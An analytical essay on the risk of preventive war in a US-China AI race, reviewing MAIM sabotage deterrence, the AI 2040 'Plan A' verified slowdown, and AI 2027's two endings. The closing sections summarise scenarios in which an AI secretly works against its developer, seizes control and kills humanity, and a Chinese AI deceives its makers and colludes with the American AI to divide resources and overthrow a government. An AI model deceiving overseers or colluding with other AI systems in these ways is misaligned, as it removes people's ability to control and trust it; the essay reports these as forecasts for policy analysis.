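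The last row of the table, however, shows that a state already far behind has little to gain from a war it would almost certainly lose. With the numbers above, the trailing state attacks only if its present chance of winning is higher than about 0.2. A wide lead can therefore be safe once it exists, as both older theories hold, but the transition from near-parity to that lead, which Anthropic wants completed in under two years, is dangerous.

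In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland uses historical cases to argue that states start major wars when they are strong but expect a deep and unavoidable decline. This reverses Organski's prediction, since Copeland's attacker is the state at or near the top. China fits the theory only partly, because it would be declining relative to the United States but has never been the dominant power. Copeland's states also attack while they still think they have a good chance of winning, so his theory applies best if China is near military parity with the United States when it concludes that American AI is about to end that parity.

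### The trap in racing for superintelligence

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply this reasoning to proposals for a government project to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. They take the assumptions of people who want America to race, chiefly Aschenbrenner and Amodei, and argue that if those assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous. They do not try to predict for themselves what superintelligence would do.

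Racing makes sense, they say, only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage and governments know this. To be decisive, the advantage would have to arrive as a sudden jump, because rivals could match a gradual improvement. It would also have to cancel nuclear deterrence, since otherwise a country with nuclear weapons could still threaten retaliation. But if China's leaders believed all this, they would regard an American project as a threat to their state's existence. They would take Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" as confirmation. They might then launch a limited cyber or conventional attack on American data centres or chip factories, gambling that Washington would not respond with nuclear war.

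Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of this:

- China does not realise what superintelligence would mean. But then, they argue, it is not racing and America has no need to.
- America keeps the project secret, which is unlikely when it needs enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and thousands of people.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning the race itself. The two sides would then have to be so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

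Stealing the American models would let China erase the lead without attacking, so China has more reason to attack if it cannot steal them.

The first of these replies is hasty, because fear of a Chinese superintelligence is only one motive for wanting a lead. Anthropic also wants it for economic strength and influence over global norms, and those reasons would remain even if Beijing had no interest in superintelligence. China could also take an interest in superintelligence only after America had begun pursuing it for other reasons. The trap fully applies only to those who say that America must race because China already is.

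Katzke and Futerman base their remedy on the view that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They think the situation is different because racing risks losing control of the AI and handing a few people enough power to end American democracy. In their illustration, both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With those payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even far from perfect inspections could be good enough.

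The result depends heavily on the 10 and the 2. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026) models the same two countries, starting with a prisoner's dilemma in which both sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding "wonder weapons" or the chance of a pre-emptive strike makes matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the models include the shared risks of misuse, proliferation and loss of control. In both papers, then, shared risks make restraint rational, but Katzke and Futerman assume that governments already feel those risks strongly.

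### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal for living with this danger is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They accept that states will attack threatening AI projects and want to turn the threat of attack into a source of stability. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

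A state that sees a rival making a bid for dominance could escalate in stages. It could spy on the project, then use insiders or hackers to secretly spoil the training of a model. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the less drastic methods would usually be enough. Defence is much harder. Building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

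In their account, Beijing has the same motive whatever the Americans intend. If the United States builds superintelligence, China will be at its mercy, unless the Americans lose control of the system, which would endanger China along with everyone else. They conclude that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would most likely end in extreme escalation, and that the threat of sabotage already constrains both countries, whether or not they recognize it.

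Fearon's model shows why the idea is attractive. He points out that the declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting later instead of giving in to new demands, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no need to attack now. A standing ability to sabotage the rival's AI would serve that purpose. China could tolerate an American lead in models as long as it was confident it could stop the final step to a decisive advantage.

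A threat to attack works only while the attack remains possible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an early 2026 essay for RAND's Geopolitics of AGI series, Mazarr points out that a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could block the attack. China would therefore have to attack before the United States reached that point, without knowing when it would come. Mazarr also doubts that either country could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Because the attack would be hard to carry out and its deadline hard to detect, each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia".

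Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither superpower could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on both sides being ready to strike first. As safeguards, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments tell each other in advance what would provoke each level of response, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that a rival could distinguish a dangerous project from a chatbot service. These measures would help, but inspections would also show a rival where to strike. Mazarr seems right on the central point that sabotage can slow a project at a tolerable risk while the stakes are moderate, but is least dependable when a decisive advantage is near.

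### Four views of the danger

The most recent statement of the case, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (October 2026), is more cautious. It identifies three dangers in racing: being overtaken by a rival, causing a war, and losing human control of the technology. It treats preventive war as a real possibility but gives several reasons why it might not happen. The paper also finds it unclear how Aschenbrenner's plan was meant to work. On its reading, he assumed that America could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the regime with acceptable losses.

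The four works differ most on whether leaders understand the stakes, whether they could see the decisive moment coming, and how much the winner would gain.

| Work | Awareness | Visibility | Size of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Manhattan Trap* | Both governments understand the stakes (assumed for the argument) | A project on this scale cannot stay secret | Decisive, sudden, and able to cancel nuclear deterrence |
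| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Deterrence needs both sides to know that each is ready to sabotage | Spies can learn enough to time an attack | Possibly complete dominance, or disaster for everyone |
| Mazarr's essay | Neither side yet expects a sudden defeat | No clear threshold, and unreliable intelligence | Uneven gains that arrive slowly |
| *The Triple Risk* | Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction | AI is hard to count, but an obvious explosion in capability would raise the danger | Unknown, and the AI itself might end up with it |

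Mazarr's position matches the third row of the worked example. He expects superintelligence to come in many small steps, reaching some fields years before others, with further delays while people test discoveries and build factories. If so, no single step would be worth a war. Katzke and Futerman agree that gradual progress would probably not produce a decisive advantage. They disagree with Mazarr mainly about whether a sudden jump is worth planning for, and less about how states behave.

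### Reasons to doubt that anyone would attack

A government will fight to prevent a rival's decisive advantage only if it believes such an advantage is possible. Rendall and colleagues think that most policymakers will dismiss superintelligence until they have experience of it, and that this complacency lowers the risk of war but raises the risk of an accident. They do not think China is obviously racing to build superintelligence, and Mazarr likewise finds that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual contest. This disbelief is the best explanation for why no such attack has happened so far, but it is a weak guarantee for the future because beliefs can change much faster than arsenals. Public statements such as President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, could change beliefs in Beijing.

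The cost of attacking a nuclear-armed state is a stronger objection. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing projects. In the bargaining model, nuclear weapons favor peace in two ways. They raise the cost of war, and they limit how far power can shift, because a country that can still destroy American cities keeps much of its bargaining power however capable American AI becomes. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon himself has since argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If Beijing agrees with him, it expects its prospects to fall only a little, as in the second row of the table, and has no reason to start a war.

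The case therefore holds only if Chinese leaders expect their deterrent to fail later and think they could tolerate the consequences of a limited attack now. It is possible for both conditions to be met, but difficult. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to stop an unfavourable change in the balance of power. A government might take a similar risk if it became clear that a rival's AI systems had begun to improve themselves very quickly.

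A rival may not be able to tell when the United States is close to a decisive advantage. Nobody can hide a giant data centre from satellites, as Katzke and Futerman point out, but satellites can't show whether the models inside have started to design better successors. Rendall and colleagues add that even the developers' own measurements of AI are imprecise. A government that is unsure may never act, or it may act on a false alarm, especially in a crisis that began over something else.

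It is also doubtful that an attack would remove the threat for long. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, criticise the standard theory for never specifying how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the worked example, the winner settles the matter for good. A strike on data centres would destroy chips but leave the engineers and their knowledge, and the United States would rebuild with more secrecy and less goodwill. An attack that delayed the United States by only a year or two would be worth much less than 3.5. This makes a single strike less likely than repeated sabotage that each side can deny.

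A war over Taiwan may be the more realistic danger. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims it. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. This could happen even if Chinese leaders did not believe in superintelligence. They already want the island, and the race would give them another reason to act if waiting seemed to favour the Americans.

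These objections make deliberate preventive war look unlikely while American models are several months ahead and that lead leaves nuclear deterrence intact. They are much weaker near a visible breakthrough. Specialists disagree widely about how likely such a war is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the estimates and a RAND team led by Zachary Burdette at the low end.

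### Whether the leader can reassure its rival

Patell and Guest, who work at two AI policy institutes, ask how the United States could prevent such a war without giving up its lead. Their answer is restraint, which means convincing rivals that the United States would not "trample" them, or use AI to threaten their survival, even if it easily could. They argue that this would benefit the United States, since even a war it won would be terrible.

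Promises are not enough to reassure rivals, so America would need a costly signal of its good intentions, but many of the usual ones fail. A government that secretly planned to dominate the world would also spend a large sum to appear well-intentioned, because it would gain even more from avoiding an early attack. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but in the model it has to be at least as large as the gain from dominance. Damage to America's reputation is unlikely to be that large, since a country with a decisive strategic advantage could stop caring what others think. A change of president could also make a sincere promise worthless.

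They therefore turn to guarantees that would make trampling difficult or impossible. Some would rely on mechanisms built into AI chips, which could in principle prevent the chips from running systems with certain dangerous abilities. A rival that could verify the mechanisms would have less to fear. The technology might need several more years of development. Even then, an AI system that could not design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that other people could turn into weapons. It could also help build a successor without the limits. China would also need to know that America had no secret data centres full of unrestricted chips.

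America could also place assets with a third party that would seize or destroy them if America broke its word. Patell and Guest suggest AI chips, which American companies could keep in a foreign country and use remotely. Chips would be better than money because a country that AI had made enormously rich might care little about losing money but would still need chips to run its AI. America might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to do so while attacking its main target. Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, and systems that would automatically disable important American assets after an American first strike. They admit that Washington is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

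More ordinary steps are available now. Congress could take back some control over the use of force, the government could appoint people with a record of restraint, and developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave. Each step is weak by itself, and some could backfire. For example, new rules for AI-designed weapons would give Beijing reason to think such weapons were on the way.

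Reassurance would do little if China were certain that America was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. But China will probably be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether America is close to it, and what America would do with it. Reassurance then only has to keep Chinese leaders from seeing enough danger to justify a war. It also doesn't have to last forever if they expect to catch up eventually.

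The worked example shows roughly how much reassurance is needed. Suppose the trailing state expects to keep its present share of 0.4 unless the leader tramples it, in which case its share falls to 0.05. If war costs 0.5, the trailing state stays at peace only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is below about 16 percent. If war costs 3, it stays at peace until that chance reaches about 95 percent. Modest signals can therefore help when war already looks very costly. If Chinese leaders thought they could cripple the American project at little cost, the same signals would have to be extremely convincing. Defending data centres against low-cost attacks may help keep the peace as much as any promise, provided the defences do not look like preparation for a final sprint to decisive advantage.

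### What a good ending requires

On this view, things end well if no country approaches a decisive strategic advantage faster than its rivals can adjust. The writers propose different ways to achieve this. Katzke and Futerman want both governments to agree not to build superintelligence and to check on each other. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept a long standoff in which the fear of sabotage delays superintelligence. Mazarr wants the two countries to promise publicly not to attack each other's AI programmes, America to keep up in AI without trying to disable its rival, and each country to make itself hard to cripple, so that neither has to fear a sudden defeat. Rendall and colleagues put most weight on joint safety research, which would help whichever country gets there first. Only Patell and Guest think a good outcome could include overwhelming American superiority, provided America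 had first accepted binding limits on its own conduct.

All of these endings leave the trailing state with something it can rely on, such as a working nuclear deterrent, the ability to disrupt a rival's project, or chips held outside the leader's control. This is their main difference from Anthropic's good scenario, in which China's weakness keeps the peace. Peace could survive a 12-to-24-month lead in models that grew slowly and left China's deterrent intact, but not a lead that doubled every few months while American officials talked about permanent superiority.

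The leader can make itself safer by giving up some of the power that its lead would have brought. Fearon notes that a rising state may have good reason to do this, and that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains so that nobody would have a motive for preventive war. The AI equivalent would be for America to share or limit some of its new strength before its rivals became desperate. This is easiest while the lead is still small, but that is also when America has the least proof that it needs to.

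## The case for trading the lead for an agreement

If a growing lead is dangerous, the United States may benefit most from trading it for an agreement. The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a forecast of an AI race between the United States and China, built a scenario on that idea, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. In it, the two governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, ten years later than it would otherwise have arrived.

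The scenario recommends this course but does not predict it. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says that the American government in the story makes only good choices, but everyone else has to behave believably. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, published the post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further, with a draft agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China halts dangerous advances until development can proceed safely. The AI Futures Project lists a similar shutdown, Plan S, among its alternatives and concedes that it might be better than Plan A. It prefers Plan A mainly because it expects a shutdown to collapse eventually, with less safety research done in the meantime.

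### What each country gives and gets

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide to the scenario and its supplements, places the story's turning point in 2029, when an American president proposes a joint slowdown. Beijing accepts because it is worried about lost jobs, unrest, rogue AI, and what America might do to China if it reached superintelligence first. Both countries pause all new model training for the rest of the year while they count each other's chips, and most of the world joins them in a body called the Consortium.

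Development resumes in 2030 under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. They pause again in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, and use those systems to work on making more powerful ones trustworthy. In 2040 they begin moving carefully to superintelligence. Each country regulates its own companies throughout.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, explained the exchange in a July interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. "We're not giving up our compute lead", he said. America would give up its lead in algorithms (the methods for building AI) and the chance to reach superintelligence first. In return, China would stop racing and admit inspectors, and the parties would fix shares of the world's compute at 35 percent for America, 20 percent for China and 45 percent for everyone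 else.

In what Alexander calls "an enforced tie", China gives up its hope of overtaking America in compute. In return, it gets American research, time to catch up and protection from a sudden American breakaway.

Kokotajlo also says that America would lose little by sharing its algorithms now, because Chinese intelligence has probably stolen most of them already. If he is right, offering them would give Beijing little reason to make a deal. America's real concession would then be its promise not to use its compute to race ahead.

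### Counting chips and publishing research

Plan A regulates chips because they are easier to find than software. Only a handful of factories make them, and a leading model needs enormous numbers of them, housed in data centres visible from space. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that serves as a unit of compute), or the equivalent, declare their holdings first. Within a year, every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's compute, about 2,800 H100s, has accounted for its chips. Analysts from many countries compare buyers' lists with sellers', and inspectors visit the sites.

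About 1 percent of chip sales still can't be traced, mostly because smugglers kept no records. Satellites find the data centres that hold half of those chips, and the governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest. Existing data centres can keep serving customers, but each country installs devices in the other's to check that nobody is training a new model.

Alexander puts the share of compute that might stay hidden a little higher, at 1.5 percent. Even 1 percent would be nearly three million H100s by the scenario's numbers. The scenario estimates that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is one reason it calls for the deal to achieve its purpose by 2040.

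Kokotajlo has a second answer for people who think a secret project would be much faster. He argues that if such a project could reach superintelligence in two years, today's companies, which have far more compute, could do so in a few months, and the present race would be even more dangerous than he fears. That is a good reason to prefer the deal to a race, but the deal would not protect anyone from a secret project that fast.

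A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China would gain by signing the deal and cheating, since the deal would slow America anyway. But the deal would also slow the 98 or 99 percent of China's compute that inspectors could see. This bargain would appeal mainly to a government that expected to lose an open race, and Plan A unfortunately depends on Beijing expecting to lose.

The plan also requires developers to publish almost everything about how they train AI, including research logs posted online as the work happens. Conversations with customers stay private, and the finished models are not freely downloadable. Kokotajlo trusts this more than periodic audits, because a company could misbehave between visits or persuade a few officials that dangerous work was harmless, whereas rival companies would have every reason to expose it. Publication would also make it harder to build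 secret loyalties into a model. The drawback is that a secret project can read the results too, so the open projects have to advance slowly enough not to help it much.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an independent Oxford report, gives the verification scheme some support. It found that with a serious effort, governments could probably verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years. But Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own assessment lists core parts of the system as not started or behind schedule.

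Kokotajlo replies that the technology only makes verification cheaper. Inspectors could start today by checking that the chips are cold and switched off, and a crash programme could have transparent data centres running in 6 to 18 months. He estimates that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars. Leaving most of the world's AI chips idle for a year would cost far more, so in practice political support for an agreement probably does depend on having the devices ready.

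### Data centres as hostages

A long slowdown creates its own danger because the world keeps building data centres. A country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033, simply because it had more compute. If the agreement then collapsed, the race would be faster than the one it had prevented.

The proposed remedy is mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country puts its new data centres where the other can destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. In the scenario, China builds in Canada and America builds in Mongolia. Chips could also contain a switch that turns them off unless the rival keeps sending a code. If the deal fails, each side loses what it has built since signing, and both return roughly to where they were in 2029.

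This is a less dangerous form of the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. It also resembles Patell and Guest's idea of keeping chips abroad, except that both countries do it.

Friedman argues that such exposed assets invite a first strike, because a government that fears losing its data centres in a crisis may seize or destroy the other side's first. The researcher Tom Davidson, by contrast, doubts that Washington would carry out the threat. Destroying Chinese compute would mean losing American compute in return, which by the mid-2030s could wreck the economy, so Washington might let a violation pass.

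Kokotajlo accepts that the cost of destroying data centres would be huge. He says it should be, so that governments do it only to stop something worse and not over a dispute about tariffs. He admits that in a doubtful case the other governments might be afraid to act and simply hope that the violator's AI was safe. Davidson would avoid the problem by restricting new data centres and letting algorithms improve instead. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but he prefers to expand compute because people can switch off a data centre but can't undo the discovery of an algorithm.

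### Parity by consent

Plan A deliberately closes the gap in AI models. By the mid-2030s dozens of companies in many countries are at or near the frontier, so China reaches parity in AI capability with the dominant state. Such parity is dangerous according to power transition theory, so Plan A has to keep China satisfied.

Power transition theory lends some support to an agreement. Unlike Organski's latecomers, China in Plan A helps write the rules, can punish America for breaking them, and shares in the gains. Kokotajlo adds that the longer the deal lasted, the more a breakdown would hurt both countries.

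The fixed shares of compute are harder to reconcile with a satisfied China. By 2035 in the scenario, AI systems and robots do about 85 percent of all work, measured by value, so compute matters about as much as population did in Organski's account of national power. China would have agreed in 2029, when it was losing, to keep the smaller share. Several years later, with models as good as America's, it might want new terms.

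Unequal growth could also upset the balance. In Alexander's example, if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, America would gain a ninefold advantage within ten years. The governments in the scenario therefore also limit growth, to about one doubling a year. Organski thought established powers lacked this kind of control.

Bargaining theory gives more support to the plan, because the plan replaces a sudden shift in power with small steps that both sides have agreed to. The danger is greatest before the two sides sign an agreement and after one collapses.

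Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders currently believe that time is on their side. They would want a deal only if they began to fear losing control of AI or realised that they could not catch up. But leaders who despair of catching up also have a motive for preventive war, so if fear of America makes Beijing willing to negotiate, Washington has to make its offer before that fear leads Beijing to attack.

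The proposed long-term answer to the commitment problem is AI itself. In Alexander's account, governments hand control of their nuclear weapons around 2040 to AI systems they have good reason to trust, while people continue to make ordinary policy. Those systems would be the outside enforcer that the bargaining model lacks. But if the tests of their trustworthiness were wrong, nobody could take the weapons back.

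### Plan B and a lead won by force

Plan B begins with the same president announcing an American-led coalition. Countries that join get access to the best AI and a share of the benefits, and the rest "will become our adversaries". The government merges the main American laboratories into one project under the president's control, sabotages Chinese AI to widen the lead, and uses the extra time for safety work.

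This is the coercive strand of hegemonic stability theory, and it resembles Amodei's entente with sabotage added. It also follows the power transition theorists' advice to prevent parity, but it does so by attacking the challenger's growth, so the dominant state strikes first.

| Question | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Which way does the gap move? | It closes in models; America keeps a fixed advantage in compute | It widens, if the sabotage works |
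| What does the trailing state do? | Bargains, admits inspectors and perhaps hides some chips | Retaliates with cyberattacks, then physical sabotage |
| Who pays for safety? | Both countries, by slowing down; America also shares its algorithms | America, with time gained by sabotage |
| Why do others comply? | They can watch their rivals, and cheating could cost them their newest data centres | Allies want the best AI; rivals face attack |
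| What keeps the ending in place? | Growing benefits and mutual exposure, then trusted AI | Nothing: by 2031 the choice is between war and handing over to AI |

Other countries ask how they can check that America is using its power safely. Washington has no good answer because it will not allow foreign inspectors into its data centres. Kokotajlo says talks fail for this reason in all the short scenarios in which the countries keep racing. Refusing inspections looks like ordinary caution, but only inspections could make an American promise believable.

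The authors have "complicated feelings" about Plan B. Done well, it might buy more time than a laboratory could by slowing down on its own. But they think the risk of war is high and fear that a president would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

### The authors' odds

Five of the six authors estimated how likely each plan is to happen. The last two columns of the table show what one of them, Eli Lifland, estimated would follow if America attempted the plan starting in early 2029. A takeover here means that AI with its own goals seizes control from people.

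| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage of China | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: domestic regulation, without sabotage | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C: leading laboratory slows down by itself | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

The figures come from Hamamoto's report of the project's supplement comparing the plans. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. On the interview page, the odds that something like Plan A happens are slightly higher, at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under it at roughly 15 percent. Lawfare's introduction to another interview notes that he had already changed his estimate of how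 likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

Friedman quotes the same 3 to 15 percent and adds that the project's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that estimate and Lifland's 72 percent describe the same deal, about four in ten of the failed or damaged deals would have to end without a takeover, even if every surviving deal did. The authors expect even a failed deal to leave behind better safety research and a public that understands AI, but this benefit also depends on somebody destroying the new data centres.

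Past agreements do not suggest better odds for Plan A, which needs to last about eleven years. Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades before being suspended in 2023 and expiring in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

The authors have also run about a hundred war games. In most, people played governments and companies about to automate AI research. America and China quite often agreed to shut AI down, but usually after a system had already escaped. About ten games began with an informal agreement on something like Plan A, and these went better on average. In roughly two failures, the players limited compute without making research transparent and learned little about safety, and then a new American administration lifted the limits. The games help find weak points, but they provide little evidence about whether governments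 would sign, because the games that went better assumed that governments had already agreed in principle.

### Whether any terms suit both capitals

Friedman's main objection is that the United States and China can share a danger and still disagree about how to divide power. Plan A attracts Beijing by giving it algorithms, time and a place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage might pass in Washington, but Beijing would see it as containment. Inspections cannot help if no division of power is acceptable to both governments.

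In the interview, Kokotajlo responds to this worry by saying that the terms can be adjusted. He argues that the fixed American advantage in compute is already a concession to the United States, and that anyone who finds the plan too generous to China can ask for more concessions. He has no strong view on where the bargaining should end. But if both governments care only about their relative power, every adjustment helps one exactly as much as it hurts the other.

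A simple example shows when both countries could accept a deal. Suppose they are dividing future influence worth 1, and both are optimistic. Washington expects to win 0.8 of it by racing and Beijing expects 0.5, unless an uncontrolled AI leaves both with nothing. If they put that risk at 5 percent, racing is worth 0.76 to Washington and 0.475 to Beijing. These add up to more than 1, so no division satisfies both and Friedman is right. At a risk of 50 percent they add up to 0.65, so a division could leave both better off than racing. A deal that removes the risk entirely becomes possible once both governments put the risk of racing above about 23 percent.

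Plan A carries some risk, but on Lifland's figures it would still leave 0.72 to divide, compared with 0.325 from racing. The belief that acceptable terms exist therefore depends on this estimate of the danger, and both governments would have to come much closer to sharing it. Friedman doubts that understanding the danger would be enough for Beijing, because Chinese leaders might be convinced of the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to better AI under foreign inspection.

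He also thinks the plan relies on each country having the other's strengths. China, which is good at directing industry, would suddenly have to open up to auditors, and America, where companies own the data centres and the Senate must approve treaties, would have to reorganise its industry by command. He would start instead with crisis hotlines, limited inspections and concessions that either side can withdraw.

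Kokotajlo agrees that a deal is unlikely but thinks people underestimate how fast politics can change. The United States and the Soviet Union became allies within months of Hitler's invasion in 1941. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, compares the proposal with the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly in favor of international control. According to the review, that plan was not hopelessly far from working. But the Soviet Union rejected it, and real limits on nuclear weapons took many more years.

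Since publication, Kokotajlo has changed his mind about the order of events and now thinks America should regulate its own companies first, then ask China to do the same. This would show that America was serious, and it would also slow Chinese developers, because much of their progress comes from copying American work. He suggests, as one option, making companies use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research and training. Regulating first partly answers Friedman's objection about Washington, since Congress could begin without a treaty, but America would give up some of its lead before China had offered anything in return.

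### Who decides when the two disagree

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the same forum, criticizes Plan A for covering the detection of dangerous research at length but barely addressing how the countries would decide what to forbid. For example, in the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators do not, so the president calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

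The essay calls this a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis. International agreements usually set up procedures to keep each dispute from becoming a test of strength, and a government would want to see those procedures before exposing its economy to a rival. Deterrence would also be less reliable than in the nuclear case, because radar can detect a missile launch, while warnings about AI would come from experts who disagree about whether a line of research is dangerous.

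One of the scenario's authors replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He argued that even without one, transparency and mutual exposure would be better than an unregulated race. That may be true, but it does not explain why either government would sign. Kokotajlo's greatest worry is close to the one raised in the essay. He thinks that if Plan A failed, the most likely cause would be regulators approving an AI system that was in fact dangerous.

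The essay also raises concerns about surveillance, because Plan A would let governments monitor most uses of AI in a world where nearly all business and politics runs on it. But it argues that racing would be worse for privacy, and that the plan could still work with much stronger protection for users and without its ban on freely downloadable advanced models. Those changes might make the plan easier to pass in Washington.

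The essay's remaining objection is that a confident China might see no need for an extraordinarily intrusive agreement to save it from America's lead. The essay puts that lead at about eight months in models, while China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. The author conceded that the argument for China's consent would be much weaker if China caught up or never saw a few months as dangerous, though America would then have more reason to want a deal. Kokotajlo expects the reverse problem if the lead lasts: China will eventually want to bargain, but America will think it can keep going because it is ahead.

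## American-led endings in AI 2027 and in institutes' scenario sets

*AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, already included an American government that turns down a Chinese offer because it is ahead. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) published it in April 2025 as a forecast with two endings, one in which the United States races and one in which it slows down. Researchers at other institutes have also described American-led futures without recommending them. Writers who don't recommend such a future have less reason than advocates to make American leadership look easy.

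### One story with two endings

Before the story splits into its two endings, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. China merges its best researchers into a national project led by the company DeepCent, and in February 2027 China steals one of OpenBrain's models. America retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage.

By August, DeepCent's models are two months behind OpenBrain's. The gap will probably grow, because OpenBrain's AI speeds up research 25-fold and DeepCent's only tenfold. China tries unsuccessfully to start arms control talks. The Pentagon draws up plans to strike Chinese data centres, while hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, which makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips.

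Researchers then find signs that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company. A committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using it in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| American lead in models | Two months at the vote, three by November 2027 | Gone by December 2027, regained by February 2028 |
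| What America does with it | Gives AI more and more control over research, then weapons | Gives it up to build a safer model, then wins it back with far more compute |
| How it deals with China | Refuses a pause; arms race; a treaty in 2029 | Sabotage and an arms race; a treaty in 2028; a coup in Beijing in 2030 |
| Who governs afterwards | An AI that kills humanity in 2030 | A world government under American control |

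America keeps its lead throughout AI 2027's race ending, the one that goes wrong. In November 2027, China's leader fears both rogue AI and an America strong enough to overthrow the Communist Party, so he offers large concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees. China does not attack, as power transition theory predicts when the gap in power is wide, but the peace doesn't help anyone because the Americans have lost control of their own AI.

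### A treaty that Beijing misunderstands

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, which made research 70 times faster, and replaces it with Safer-1, which makes research only 20 times faster but reasons in English that people can check. DeepCent begins to catch up. To protect the lead, in November 2027 the president uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets him direct industry for national defence. He closes the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent, compared with DeepCent's 10 percent.

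DeepCent still catches up in December, but it has so much less compute that China fears America will soon gain a permanent lead. China wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if America refuses. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate, but neither government wants to seem to give in, and they reach no agreement.

In AI 2027, America is ahead again by February 2028, and its cyberattacks are slowing Chinese progress by 40 percent. An AI system advising the president says he can hold back, make a deal, or race until America can crush China, but warns that racing could lead to nuclear war. The president chooses to race anyway, under the slogan "We win, they lose". He reasons that China might not fight, and that if it did, he could probably make a deal before the war went nuclear.

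In July 2028, the American and Chinese AIs, rather than their governments, negotiate a deal. DeepCent's AI has been deceiving its makers and cares about research and resources, not China. It secretly contacts the American AI, and the two divide the resources of space according to each side's strength, with most going to the Americans. The Chinese AI also agrees to let America replace the Chinese government in return for a few percent more of those resources.

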